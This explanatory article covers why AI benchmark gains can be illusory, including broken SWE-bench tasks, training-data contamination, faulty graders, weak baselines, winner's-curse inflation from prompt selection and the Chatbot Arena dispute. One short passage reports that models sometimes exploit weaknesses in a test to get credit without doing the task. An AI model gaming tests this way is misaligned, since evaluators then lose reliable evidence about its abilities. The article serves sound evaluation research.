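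In coding benchmarks, the tests that a proposed fix must pass serve as the answer key. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of that benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required specific details that the description left open. For example, one test imports a function by a name that isn't in the description, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In 26 others, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the description. The 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, and the true share of flawed tasks may be higher because the audit didn't cover the tasks that o3 usually solved.

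OpenAI advised developers to move to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final judgment, confirming 200 as broken. Human engineers, with five assigned to each task, put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

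The best score on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must be passes on broken tasks. Some of those passes may reflect good work, but passing a broken task is poor evidence of that.

### Finding bad items from the pattern of results

Reviews on this scale take a lot of expert time. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses statistics to choose which items the experts should read first. The method starts with a table with one row per model and one column per item, where each cell is 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.

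Their argument starts from the habit of summing up a model by its average score. If that average really captures everything the test reveals about a model, then all the items measure a single ability, and the chance that model $i$ passes item $j$ follows the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - z_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $z_j$ is the item's difficulty. A more able model has a better chance of passing any given item. Models that pass one item should therefore be more likely to pass any other, so no two items should be negatively correlated across a large set of models. An item that strong models fail and weak models pass breaks this rule, and a wrong answer key is one obvious cause.

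Truong and colleagues ranked the items in nine benchmarks this way and had reviewers check the 50 most suspicious in each. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had clear flaws. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, the reviewer found 16 invalid questions that an earlier revision had missed. In one, the grader accepted $7 but rejected $7.00, although the question gave prices to two decimal places. Such faults can reorder a leaderboard. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the earlier revision and second from the top after it.

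Truong and colleagues recommend applying the method to 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, so a developer with two configurations would have to use other people's published results. The method cannot flag an item that every model fails, because scores that are all zero cannot correlate with scores on other items. It can also flag a good item that tests a different skill from the rest, since such an item can have negative correlations. Someone therefore still has to read the flagged items.

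### Test items in the training data

Contamination means that information from the test has reached the system being tested, most often through its training data. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists it first among 44 practices that can make results look better than they are. In one of the paper's examples, the score of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra on HumanEval rose from 74.4% to 89.0% after a single exposure to the test, a gain of about 24 of the 164 items.

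OpenAI noticed contamination on SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. One task requires a parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter had appeared in a later release of the software. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the task.

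Here a flawed test combined with memorization. A hidden requirement is unfair to every model, but a model that remembers the original fix can meet it anyway. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise in the best published score over the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). OpenAI doesn't show that GPT-5.2 solved all 31 from memory, but the comparison explains why it stopped reporting the benchmark.

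A prompt edit can't change what a model saw in training, so this kind of contamination better explains a gain between two models than a gain between two prompts. But Leech and colleagues also describe leaks that a small edit can cause. A developer may add worked examples from the benchmark to the prompt, or connect the system to a document collection that happens to contain the answers.

The usual check is to compare scores on items that could have leaked with scores on items that could not. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has access to many of its problems and solutions, and Epoch AI holds out the rest. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the shared problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 42% of the held-out ones. On Tier 4 it solved 25% of the shared problems and 55% of the held-out ones, the opposite of what a leak would produce. Neither difference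 was statistically significant. With only 28 shared and 20 held-out problems in Tier 4, the comparison could easily miss a modest effect.

### Answers within reach during the test

An agent that can search the web may find all or most of the answer during the test. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. Epoch AI looked into it, and the model seemed to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

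Whether this is a fault depends on the claim. A mathematician with a library would do the same, so the result is some evidence that the system can solve research problems with the help of the literature. It is weak evidence that the system can do the reasoning the problem was designed to require. One problem is worth only about 2 percentage points on a 48-item test, but a newly added search tool could let the system solve many items this way. A developer can look for outside sources in the transcripts of newly passed items, then rerun those items without search.

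Models sometimes also exploit a weakness in the test to get credit without doing the task. Reiter warns that investigating this in detail takes a lot of time, but says that many cases can be spotted because the results are too good to be true.

### Scoring code that accepts non-answers or rejects good ones

Some of the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro had tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. The human engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the AI-assisted review found it in only 4.1%. This fault is easy to overlook because it shows up as a passing result.

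*Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) describes an extreme case of a faulty test setup on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The software that loaded the questions always listed the correct options first. A model that tended to pick the first option could therefore score far too well, and in one early run a model got a perfect 1.000. Shuffling the options for each question fixed the problem.

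An easy check for this kind of fault is to score a fake system that always returns a blank or the same option. It should score zero, or whatever guessing would score. If it scores much higher, any configuration that drifts towards the same behaviour can too.

The opposite fault can produce even larger gains. On the same benchmark, the first version of Li and colleagues' pipeline could read only 44% of one model's answers and counted the rest as wrong. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, but the harness can read only 44% of its answers, and right and wrong answers are equally likely to be readable. The model would score about 26%. Adding a sentence to the prompt that makes every answer readable would raise the score to 60%, even though the model had learned nothing.

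Such faults often affect only one of the systems being compared. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) scored the same answers on a test of image understanding in two ways, with a language-model judge and with a simple program that looked for the letter of the chosen option. All the disagreement between the two methods came from one of the three models, GPT-5 nano, which gave answers the program couldn't read on 10% of items. Counting unreadable answers separately for each configuration takes minutes and would expose this.

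### Badly run baselines

A gain also grows when the baseline scores lower than it should. The best-documented cases come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its answers. In 2025 a series of papers reported that this improved mathematical reasoning even when the rewards were useless. In one of them, random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model for mathematics, by 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems.

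Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven such papers and found that most had understated how good the models were before training. On MATH-500, the random-rewards paper reported a score of 49% before training. The critics preferred the 64.3% from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which tested many models under one standard setup. Two other papers had measured 63.6% and 64.8%. The table shows the gains recalculated from the higher baseline.

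| What the training rewarded | Gain over 49% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Agreement with the model's own majority answer | 26.5 | 11.2 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | 9.3 |
| Correct answers, with one training example | 24.4 | 9.1 |
| Nothing (random rewards) | 21.4 | 6.1 |
| Correct format only | 16.4 | 1.1 |

The gain from random rewards shrinks by more than two-thirds but doesn't vanish, given a standard error of about 2 points on 500 items. The gain from rewarding format nearly vanishes. In several of the other papers, the trained model did worse than a properly run untrained model. Chandak and colleagues list likely causes of the low baseline scores, such as a poor prompt format, a parser that missed answers, the wrong temperature and too little room for output. If training mainly taught the model to cope with these problems, a better prompt could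 have done the same.

A commenter on *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM*, the LessWrong version of the critique, raised a good objection. The critics compared the papers' scores after training with scores before training that somebody else had measured. The better harness might add 15 points to the trained models too, in which case the original gains would stand. The critics agreed that rerunning both sides would be ideal but said that, as far as they knew, the papers hadn't released the trained models. The commenter thought the papers offered too little evidence for their claims, but didn't conclude that the claims were false. The right-hand column of the table has the same weakness, because it also mixes two harnesses.

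Low baselines may not fully explain the gains either. The random-rewards paper noted that the method often failed with other model families, such as Llama 3. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, connect such conflicting findings to how well the model already matches the task. On that view, some of the surprising gains are real but don't carry over to other models.

Unequal budgets have a similar effect. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. If the evaluator counts the problem as solved when any of eight attempts succeeds, the chance is $1 - 0.7^8$, or 94%. Giving the new model eight attempts and the old one a single attempt can therefore make the new model look far better when the two are equally good. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reran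 published models with matched budgets, the same answer checker and the same version of the data. On AIME-24, a set of 30 competition problems, the gap between published and rerun scores was 7.87 points for one model and 6.14 for another, or about two problems each. Several well-known gains shrank substantially or disappeared. Tu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning works but that people have overstated how much it adds.

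People who hold this view also describe gains that come from guessing. Many tests give zero for both a wrong answer and no answer, so guessing instead of saying "I don't know" can raise a model's score but can't lower it. In a test of factual knowledge, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 questions unanswered, while a reasoning-trained model of the same family and size left 103. On the questions both models attempted, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was 12.5% accurate and the reasoning-trained model 10.0%. To check for this, evaluators can report the number of unanswered questions next to the score and compare accuracy on the questions that both configurations attempted.

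Connection errors can lower a baseline's score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that when Epoch tested Grok 4 in July 2025, these errors affected 8 of the 48 problems. Epoch sent those problems straight to scoring, which usually meant they were marked wrong. The published score was 2%, or one problem, but it would have been 19% if Grok 4 had solved all eight. In November 2025, Epoch also raised the token limit tenfold because more and more models were reaching it, but reran only some recent, strong models. Part of the difference between an old score and a new one could therefore come from the higher limit.

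Leech and colleagues call neglecting the baseline "nerfing" it. For example, when Google launched Gemini, it compared a Gemini score based on the majority vote of 32 answers with a GPT-4 Turbo score that used no voting. Leech and colleagues think nerfing can easily happen by accident, since developers spend far more time tuning their own system than a competitor's. They distinguish it from choosing the best of many runs after seeing the results, which is a separate explanation for a gain. Their catalogue shows that all these practices can occur, but they did not try to measure how often.

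### Faults in the audit

The people who check a test can make mistakes too. Li and colleagues audited five safety benchmarks with two models and recorded everything that went wrong in their own code. They changed each question in small ways and tracked how the score responded. Changing the format, for example, shouldn't affect the score, but reversing the meaning usually should.

One edit changed the labels on the answer options. The code stored the new labels where the scoring program never read them, so on two benchmarks the program used the original question every time. An automatic check missed this because it read a different file, in which almost all the edits appeared to work. Anyone reading the results would have thought the score held steady when the format changed, and taken that as a sign of a sound benchmark.

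While repairing that fault, they introduced another. The new scoring code looked for two particular words among the model's 50 most likely next words. Usually neither was there, so the code fell back on the same default verdict. They found this fault only by looking at the raw probabilities. The other six faults they describe were in the code from the start. One team's experience with one codebase can't show how common such faults are, but it does show that a fix needs testing as much as the original code.

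*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* reports a similar error. The audit looked for items on which all the models disagreed with the answer key, but a bug copied the key's answers into the models' results and cut the number of such items from 134 to 12. If nobody had noticed, the benchmark would have looked much cleaner than it was.

Careful audits also miss faults. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500 that seemed good, but at least 82 of those were flawed. A clean audit therefore makes a fault less likely but doesn't rule one out. Li and colleagues want auditors to publish a log of every fault they found in their own work, including how it looked in the results, how they discovered it and how much the numbers changed after the fix.

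The opposite mistake is to find a fault and assume that it explains the gain, when almost every benchmark has faults. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, made 120 checks for known kinds of fault and recorded whether each fault was present. It then separately estimated the fault's effect on the score where a fair comparison was possible.

For a suspicious gain, that means repairing the fault and scoring both configurations again. In the example of the 15-point gain, with 36 fixes and 6 breaks, suppose the baseline was also right in 20 of the fixes but used a format the grader rejected. The developer corrects the grader and reruns it on all the saved answers from both configurations. If nothing else changes, both configurations now pass those 20 items, which leaves 16 fixes, 6 breaks and a gain of 5 points. A fair coin would produce a split at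 least as uneven as 16 to 6 about one time in 20.

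## The view that choosing the best of many configurations explains the gain

The one-in-20 figure for the repaired grader holds only if the developer compared a single new prompt with the baseline. If the developer tried 40 prompts and kept the one with the highest score, luck alone could account for most of the 5 points that remained after the repair. The highest of many scores is too high on average, even when the items are sound and the grader is correct.

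### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this problem in decision analysis, where people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and an analyst estimates each one with an error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option and expects to get its estimated value will be disappointed by that amount on average.

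When a developer tries several prompts, each score is that prompt's true performance plus an error. The developer keeps the highest score, which can come from a good prompt or a lucky error, so its error tends to be positive. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the prize is worth.

Suppose that $N$ configurations are equally good and that their scores have independent, bell-shaped errors with the same standard error. On average, the highest score exceeds their true performance by

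$$\text{luck} = \kappa_N \times SE$$

Here $\kappa_N$ is the average of the highest of $N$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.85 for three draws, as in Smith and Winkler's example, and grows slowly with $N$.

On a 200-item benchmark with a pass rate near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 points. For 40 configurations $\kappa_N$ is about 2.2, so the winner's score is about 7.6 points too high on average. Nobody chose the baseline for its high score, so its error averages zero and all 7.6 points show up as a gain. The table gives the expected luck, in points, for other numbers of configurations and items.

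| Configurations tried | Luck in standard errors | 50 items | 200 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 10.9 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 15.3 | 7.6 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 17.7 | 8.9 | 4.0 |
| 200 | 2.7 | 19.4 | 9.7 | 4.3 |

The number of items affects the gain from luck more than the number of configurations does. Trying 20 times as many configurations less than doubles that gain, while using 20 times as many items cuts it by more than three-quarters. To gain 15 points from luck on average, the developer would need only 40 independent configurations on 50 items, but tens of thousands on 200 items.

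The usual significance test doesn't account for choosing the best of many configurations, because it assumes a single comparison. If each of 40 useless prompts has a 2.5% chance of a significant win, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one significant win is 64%.

The formula assumes that all the configurations are equally good, which is the worst case in one respect. In *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) prove that real differences can only reduce the amount by which the highest score exceeds the best configuration's true performance. If one configuration is clearly ahead, luck rarely decides the winner. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their earlier paper, give figures for three options. The expected disappointment is 0.85 if the options are equally good, 0.54 if each is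 one standard deviation better than the next, and 0.07 if the steps are three standard deviations. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.

Luck can inflate the best score more when errors aren't bell-shaped, but only up to a limit. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian derived this limit in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) and checked their proofs by computer. For ten independent scores with equal standard errors, the limit is about 2.1 standard errors, compared with an inflation of 1.5 when errors are bell-shaped.

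### Similar configurations leave less room for luck

In practice developers score all their prompts on the same items, so the errors are not independent. If the 200 items happen to be easy, every prompt's score rises. The error in each score therefore has a part that all the prompts share and a part of its own. The shared part can't affect which prompt wins, and it averages zero. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two prompts, the part that is specific to each prompt has a share $1-\rho$ of the variance. The formula becomes

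$$\text{luck} = \kappa_N \times SE \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.6, the 7.6 points from 40 prompts shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$, to 4.8 points.

A developer can estimate the luck directly from the discordant items. If two equally good prompts typically disagree on a share $d$ of the $n$ items, the pass rate cancels out and the formula simplifies to

$$\text{luck} = \kappa_N \sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

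In the example with the repaired grader, the two configurations disagree on 22 of 200 items, so $d$ is 0.11. If the 40 prompts differ from one another about as much, the best of them would show a gain of 3.6 points from luck, compared with the 5 points the developer measured.

Viakhirev and colleagues tested how much difference shared items make. They made eight configurations of one model with 7 billion parameters by changing the temperature, adding or removing worked examples, and asking for written reasoning or not. They ran each configuration on all the items they had (4,000 for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test). They treated the full results as the true performance and drew thousands of small tests from them.

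When all eight configurations answered the same 64 items, the winner's MMLU-Pro score was 3.1 points above the best configuration's true performance. When 64 items were instead divided among the configurations, eight each, the excess was 18.9 points. Eight times as many items per configuration would by itself reduce the noise by a factor of 2.8, and much of the remaining difference comes from the correlation between configurations' scores on shared items. Across all the tests, sharing items reduced the excess by a median factor of 4.9.

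### A hundred prompts that act like three

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (August 2026) measured the upward bias in the score of the prompt selected as best on three text-classification tasks: SST-2 (whether a film review is positive), Subj (whether a sentence is subjective) and AG News (what a news story is about). It used two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The researchers recorded which items each prompt got right, then used these records to simulate a developer who tries 1 to 100 prompts on 20 to 200 items and reports the best score. The bias grew with the number of prompts and was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items. On Subj, it reached 8.8 points with 100 prompts and 100 items.

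The study also estimated that pools of 105 to 111 prompts were equivalent to only 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. Prompts written by a language model were the most alike, although the researchers had expected them to add variety. A hundred of them were equivalent to roughly two to four independent prompts, while a hundred handwritten or paraphrased prompts were equivalent to 14 to 24.

These results don't fit the simple formula well. On 100 items the standard error is at most 5 points, so luck should add less than 5 points to the best of 3.5 independent prompts. A bias of 8.8 points would take about 16 independent prompts. The mismatch is possibly because corrections for selection often replace $\kappa_N$ with the approximation $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, which is much too large when $N$ is small. For 3.5 prompts it gives 1.6 standard errors instead of 0.9. The estimate of 1.5 to 3.5 independent prompts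 is good evidence that the prompts were very alike, but a developer should check which version of the formula it was made for before using it in the one above.

The study compared six ways of reporting the winner's score:

- leaving it uncorrected
- using a simple split of the items
- subtracting an allowance for luck based on the full number of prompts
- subtracting an allowance based on the effective number of independent prompts
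- cross-fitting, in which different parts of the data take turns choosing and scoring
- bootstrapping, which estimates the bias by redrawing the items many times

The study judged the methods on bias, mean squared error and how often their 90% intervals contained the true value. The allowance based on the effective number did better than the one based on the full number on all three measures, and no other method had a lower mean squared error. The allowance based on the full number overshot so badly that the study rates it worse than reporting nothing.

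Simulations from stored records might miss something about a live search, in which each prompt depends on the results of earlier ones. The researchers therefore ran an evolutionary prompt search called EvoPromptGA, and its measured bias fell within the range they had predicted on all three tasks. They also found that, when dividing a fixed budget between prompts and items, nearly all of it should go to items if the model was already close to its best possible score. Where there was more room to improve, trying more prompts kept helping. These results come from small models on sorting tasks and may not apply to agents or long written answers.

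### When a program does the searching

The strongest recent evidence for this view comes from systems that rewrite their own prompts. Such a system proposes a change, scores it on a small set of items, and keeps it if the score rises. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) compared the gains implied by these scores with the gains on 600 items that played no part in developing or choosing the prompt.

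One of the systems was GEPA, a prompt optimizer in which a language model analyzes failures and rewrites the instruction. GEPA returns the version that scores best on a set of validation items. Another was a simple loop in which a model rewrites its own instruction. The table shows the results when each system started from an instruction that was already good. The tasks were classifying questions by type (TREC) and sorting customers' messages to a bank (Banking77).

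| System and task | Apparent gain, 16 items | Gain on untouched items | Apparent gain, 256 items | Gain on untouched items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Simple loop, TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Simple loop, Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

With 16 items, a gain of 25 points is only four more passes. A developer who saw it in the optimizer's output could easily mistake it for a breakthrough. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so Hu and Tang's finding concerns the scores GEPA uses for selection, not those results.

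An inflated gain can still be partly real. When GEPA started from a basic instruction with 16 validation items, its score on TREC rose by 38.8 points, while accuracy on untouched items rose by 19.2. On Banking77, the gains were 18.8 and 1.2 points.

Selection can inflate a gain even without many candidates. After the first rewrite of a basic instruction, only 4% to 39% of further rewrites were improvements. Suppose a system tests a single rewrite that is truly worse than the current prompt by one standard error, and accepts it only if its measured gain is positive. If the rewrite is accepted, its measured gain exceeds its true gain by about 1.5 standard errors on average.

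Hu and Tang's formula, which accounts for correlated candidates and this acceptance rule, predicted the average overstatement well for a single round. In the first round of the simple loop with 16 items, accepted changes overstated their gains by 9.1 points on average and the formula predicted 9.0, though it was off by several points on individual tasks. Later rounds reuse the same items, which can make the overstatement smaller or larger than the formula predicts. A prompt that won by luck has an inflated score, which makes it harder for the next candidate to beat, and changes accepted against such a prompt overstated their gains by less than predicted. But for GEPA, in the cases with a large overstatement, the overstatement was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction.

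### Selection that leaves no list of candidates

A developer who used an optimizer may describe the result as one new prompt, but in one of Hu and Tang's settings, GEPA's pool held 91 programs by the end of the run. The winner's curse depends on how many scores could have become the reported one, and often nobody counts them.

Choosing the best of several random seeds is the clearest case. A seed fixes the random choices in training or sampling, so runs of the same configuration with different seeds differ only by chance. Viakhirev and colleagues trained one image classifier with different seeds. Among eight of these versions, the highest score on 64 shared items was on average 0.8 points above the best version's true performance. The effect can be larger for agents, whose scores varied by several points from run to run in Bjarnason and colleagues' data. Developers also save a model at many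 points during training, and choosing the checkpoint with the best score is the same kind of selection.

A developer can also select the measure. A team might run a useless prompt edit on ten separate 200-item benchmarks and write about the one where it helped most. If each gain has a standard error of 3.5 points, the largest will average about 5.4 points. The same answers can also get different scores depending on whether the metric is the first attempt, the majority of five attempts, or partial credit. If a language model does the scoring, a team that tries five judge prompts and keeps the one that "shows the improvement best" has selected a gain without changing the system.

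Five seeds, four checkpoints and two metrics give 40 possible scores for what the developer thinks of as one configuration. These scores would be highly correlated, so choosing the highest would inflate the result by well below 7.6 points on 200 items, but still by some amount.

A developer may also decide when to stop testing based on the results. If a developer compares two equally good configurations after 50, 100, 150 and 200 items, and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level, the chance of finding a significant difference is about 13%. de la Pena and colleagues extend their formula for the best of several configurations to tests that stop in this way.

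On a public leaderboard, selection happens even if every developer submits one model and reports its score honestly, because readers look at the top. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) used a resampling method called RULER to estimate that the leaders' scores on 14 benchmarks were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models and 500 tasks, two models tied for first place at 79.2%, an estimated 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in that benchmark's top score in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

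An excess of 0.9 points is too small to explain a 15-point jump, but it can easily change which model ranks first. *The Leaderboard Lottery* uses data modelled on another public leaderboard to estimate that the top-ranked model is truly the best at most 58% of the time.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-known argument about this kind of selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 50 points above another wins about 57% of the votes between them.

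In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. In their simulation, a company that tested 20 versions and kept the best raised its published rating by about 50 points, although one of the paper's summaries gives about 100 points for ten versions. They also submitted two identical copies of their own model, Aya-Vision-8B, which got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between.

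LMArena, which runs the site, objects in its official reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, that the simulated boost depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary. Its own analysis put the boost at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and found that it shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes the same case and adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences in quality between versions of a model. Helping a company find its best version is part of a benchmark's job, so only the part of the boost that comes from luck is a bias.

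Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several employees of Cohere, whose models compete on the site, co-wrote the paper, and LMArena was defending its own product.

Much of the disagreement about luck depends on how noisy the ratings are. The two identical copies had error margins of about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. The 17-point gap between them is therefore ordinary noise, as LMArena says. But a company can still benefit from noise by picking the version with the highest rating. With a standard error of 11 points, the best of 27 identical versions would get a rating about 22 points too high. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 tests implies a standard error of only about 5 points. That figure is right for versions with thousands of votes each, but too low for versions with few votes.

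LMArena is also right that fresh votes remove the bias, if they outnumber the old ones. If a rating weights all votes equally and 3,000 of them date from the private tests, 2,000 fresh votes only reduce an 11-point bias to 6.6 points. Reducing it to 1 point takes 30,000 fresh votes. LMArena promised that if a company tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes arrived. A rating based only on fresh votes would not have this bias from the start.

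Small biases can matter near the top of the leaderboard. Huang, Shen and colleagues found that removing 0.003% of the votes can change which model ranks first.

Picking the best version can mislead even when the versions really differ. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which got ratings of 1059 and 1097. That gap is a little over two standard errors, so voters may well prefer the higher-rated version. If they do, publishing it would be a real gain that fresh votes would confirm. But a company that picks the best of 27 versions still has an advantage over a company that submits one, and its higher rating isn't good evidence that it has better methods.

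Private testing also gives companies more of the site's questions, which they could use for training. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, a model trained on a mix that was 70% Arena data won 49.9% of comparisons on a related test called ArenaHard, while one trained without any won 23.5%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. Any benefit from training on the site's questions would be closer to the leaks in the previous section than to luck.

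### Test sets that stay in use for years

Most benchmarks don't get fresh questions every day, so thousands of developers may tune their systems on the same ones for years. In theory, this could inflate scores far more than picking the best of a fixed list of configurations, because each developer can use earlier scores to decide what to try next.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an extreme case in 2015. Suppose a test has 200 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 40 lists of random answers. The best list will score about 58%. The guesser can do better by reversing every list that scored below 50%, then answering each question by majority vote across all 40. This scores about 64% with 40 lists and about 79% with 200. The guesser would still score 50% on new questions.

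Two studies from 2019 looked for damage from repeated tuning on the same test and found little. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs long used to guide image recognition research. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 points on the new photographs, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and the best ones lost slightly less than the others. If years of tuning on the old test had produced the best models' scores, those models should have lost the most. The researchers concluded that the new photographs were probably a little harder.

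Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. During a competition, Kaggle shows entrants their score on one part of the test data, but it picks the winner by score on a hidden part. The two scores mostly agreed well, even though entrants had submitted many times.

Large test sets partly explain this. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 photographs, so a model with 75% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 points. The best of 1,000 independent models would gain only about 0.6 points from luck, and real models would gain less because they make many of the same mistakes. Developers also try to build systems that work, and don't normally combine random guesses as in Blum and Hardt's example. Neither study covers an automatic search that makes hundreds of choices based on 16 items.

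Hardt has since written a book about benchmarks and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway. The 2019 results are compatible with that view, because the ImageNet ranking carried over to new photographs even though the scores didn't.

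Whether choosing the best configuration explains a particular gain depends mainly on the number of items, the number of configurations and how often those configurations disagree. With 40 prompts, 50 items and disagreement on a quarter of the items, luck adds about 11 points, so a gain of that size is no evidence of improvement. With five prompts, 2,000 items and disagreement on a tenth, luck adds about 0.6 points. These figures apply to a fixed list of prompts. If earlier scores guided the search, luck can add more, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, warn that the winner's score may then no longer indicate how the whole procedure would perform on new data.

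In the example with the faulty grader, the gain before the repair was 15 points on 200 items, 42 of them discordant. If the new prompt was the best of 40 that differed from one another on about as many items, luck would account for about 5 of those points. The other 10 would still need an explanation, and a developer who attributed the whole gain to the winner's curse would have missed the faulty grader.

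## How to report the winner's score without the inflation

A developer who suspects that luck inflated a winning score can test the winner on items not used in the search. This is the simplest remedy and, if there are enough items, the best one. Other remedies correct the score statistically and differ in what they estimate and which results they need.

### Scoring the winner once on untouched items

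Before any new result arrives, the developer freezes the model version, prompt, settings, grader and metric for both the winner and the baseline. The developer then runs both once on untouched items and reports the difference. Luck from the search can't carry over, because the errors on new items are independent of the errors that made the prompt win. If none of the 40 prompts in the running example is better than the baseline, the winner's gain on untouched items will average zero, and this would be true however many prompts the developer tried.

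The baseline also needs a new run on the new items. If those items happen to be 4 points harder, comparing the winner's new score with the baseline's old one would hide a real gain of 4 points.

The main cost is the items themselves. If the two configurations disagree on a share $d$ of $n$ items, the standard error of a small gain is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. In the running example they disagree on 11% of items, so 200 untouched items give a standard error of 2.3 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain $g$ at the usual 5% level, the developer needs about

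$$n = \frac{7.8\,d}{g^2}$$

items. That is about 345 items for a gain of 5 points and 2,200 for a gain of 2 points. A disappointing result on a small set is therefore weak evidence that the gain was all luck. With 200 items, a prompt that is truly 3 points better will show no gain, or a loss, about one time in ten.

Untouched items protect only against inflation from selection. The faulty grader in the example added 10 points to the gain, and it would add about 10 points again on new items. A judge that scores the new prompt's style higher would still do so on those items. Items the developer never used can also be in the model's training data.

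### Looking at the same items again

Suppose the frozen prompt gains only 1 point on 400 untouched items. The developer then revises it, tests each revision on the same 400 items, and reports the best of five versions. Choosing the best this way brings back the winner's curse. If the five versions are equally good and any two of them disagree on 11% of items, luck adds about 1.4 points to the best score, and the chance that at least one useless version produces a significant win rises from 2.5% to as much as 12%.

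Reading the failures inflates the score more. A developer who studies ten failed items and writes an instruction for each can gain 2.5 points on the 400 items without improving any other answer.

Computer scientists have developed ways to reuse a test set by limiting what each answer reveals about it. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt et al., 2015) presents one. In another, the Ladder, a leaderboard shows a new score only if it clearly beats the previous best.

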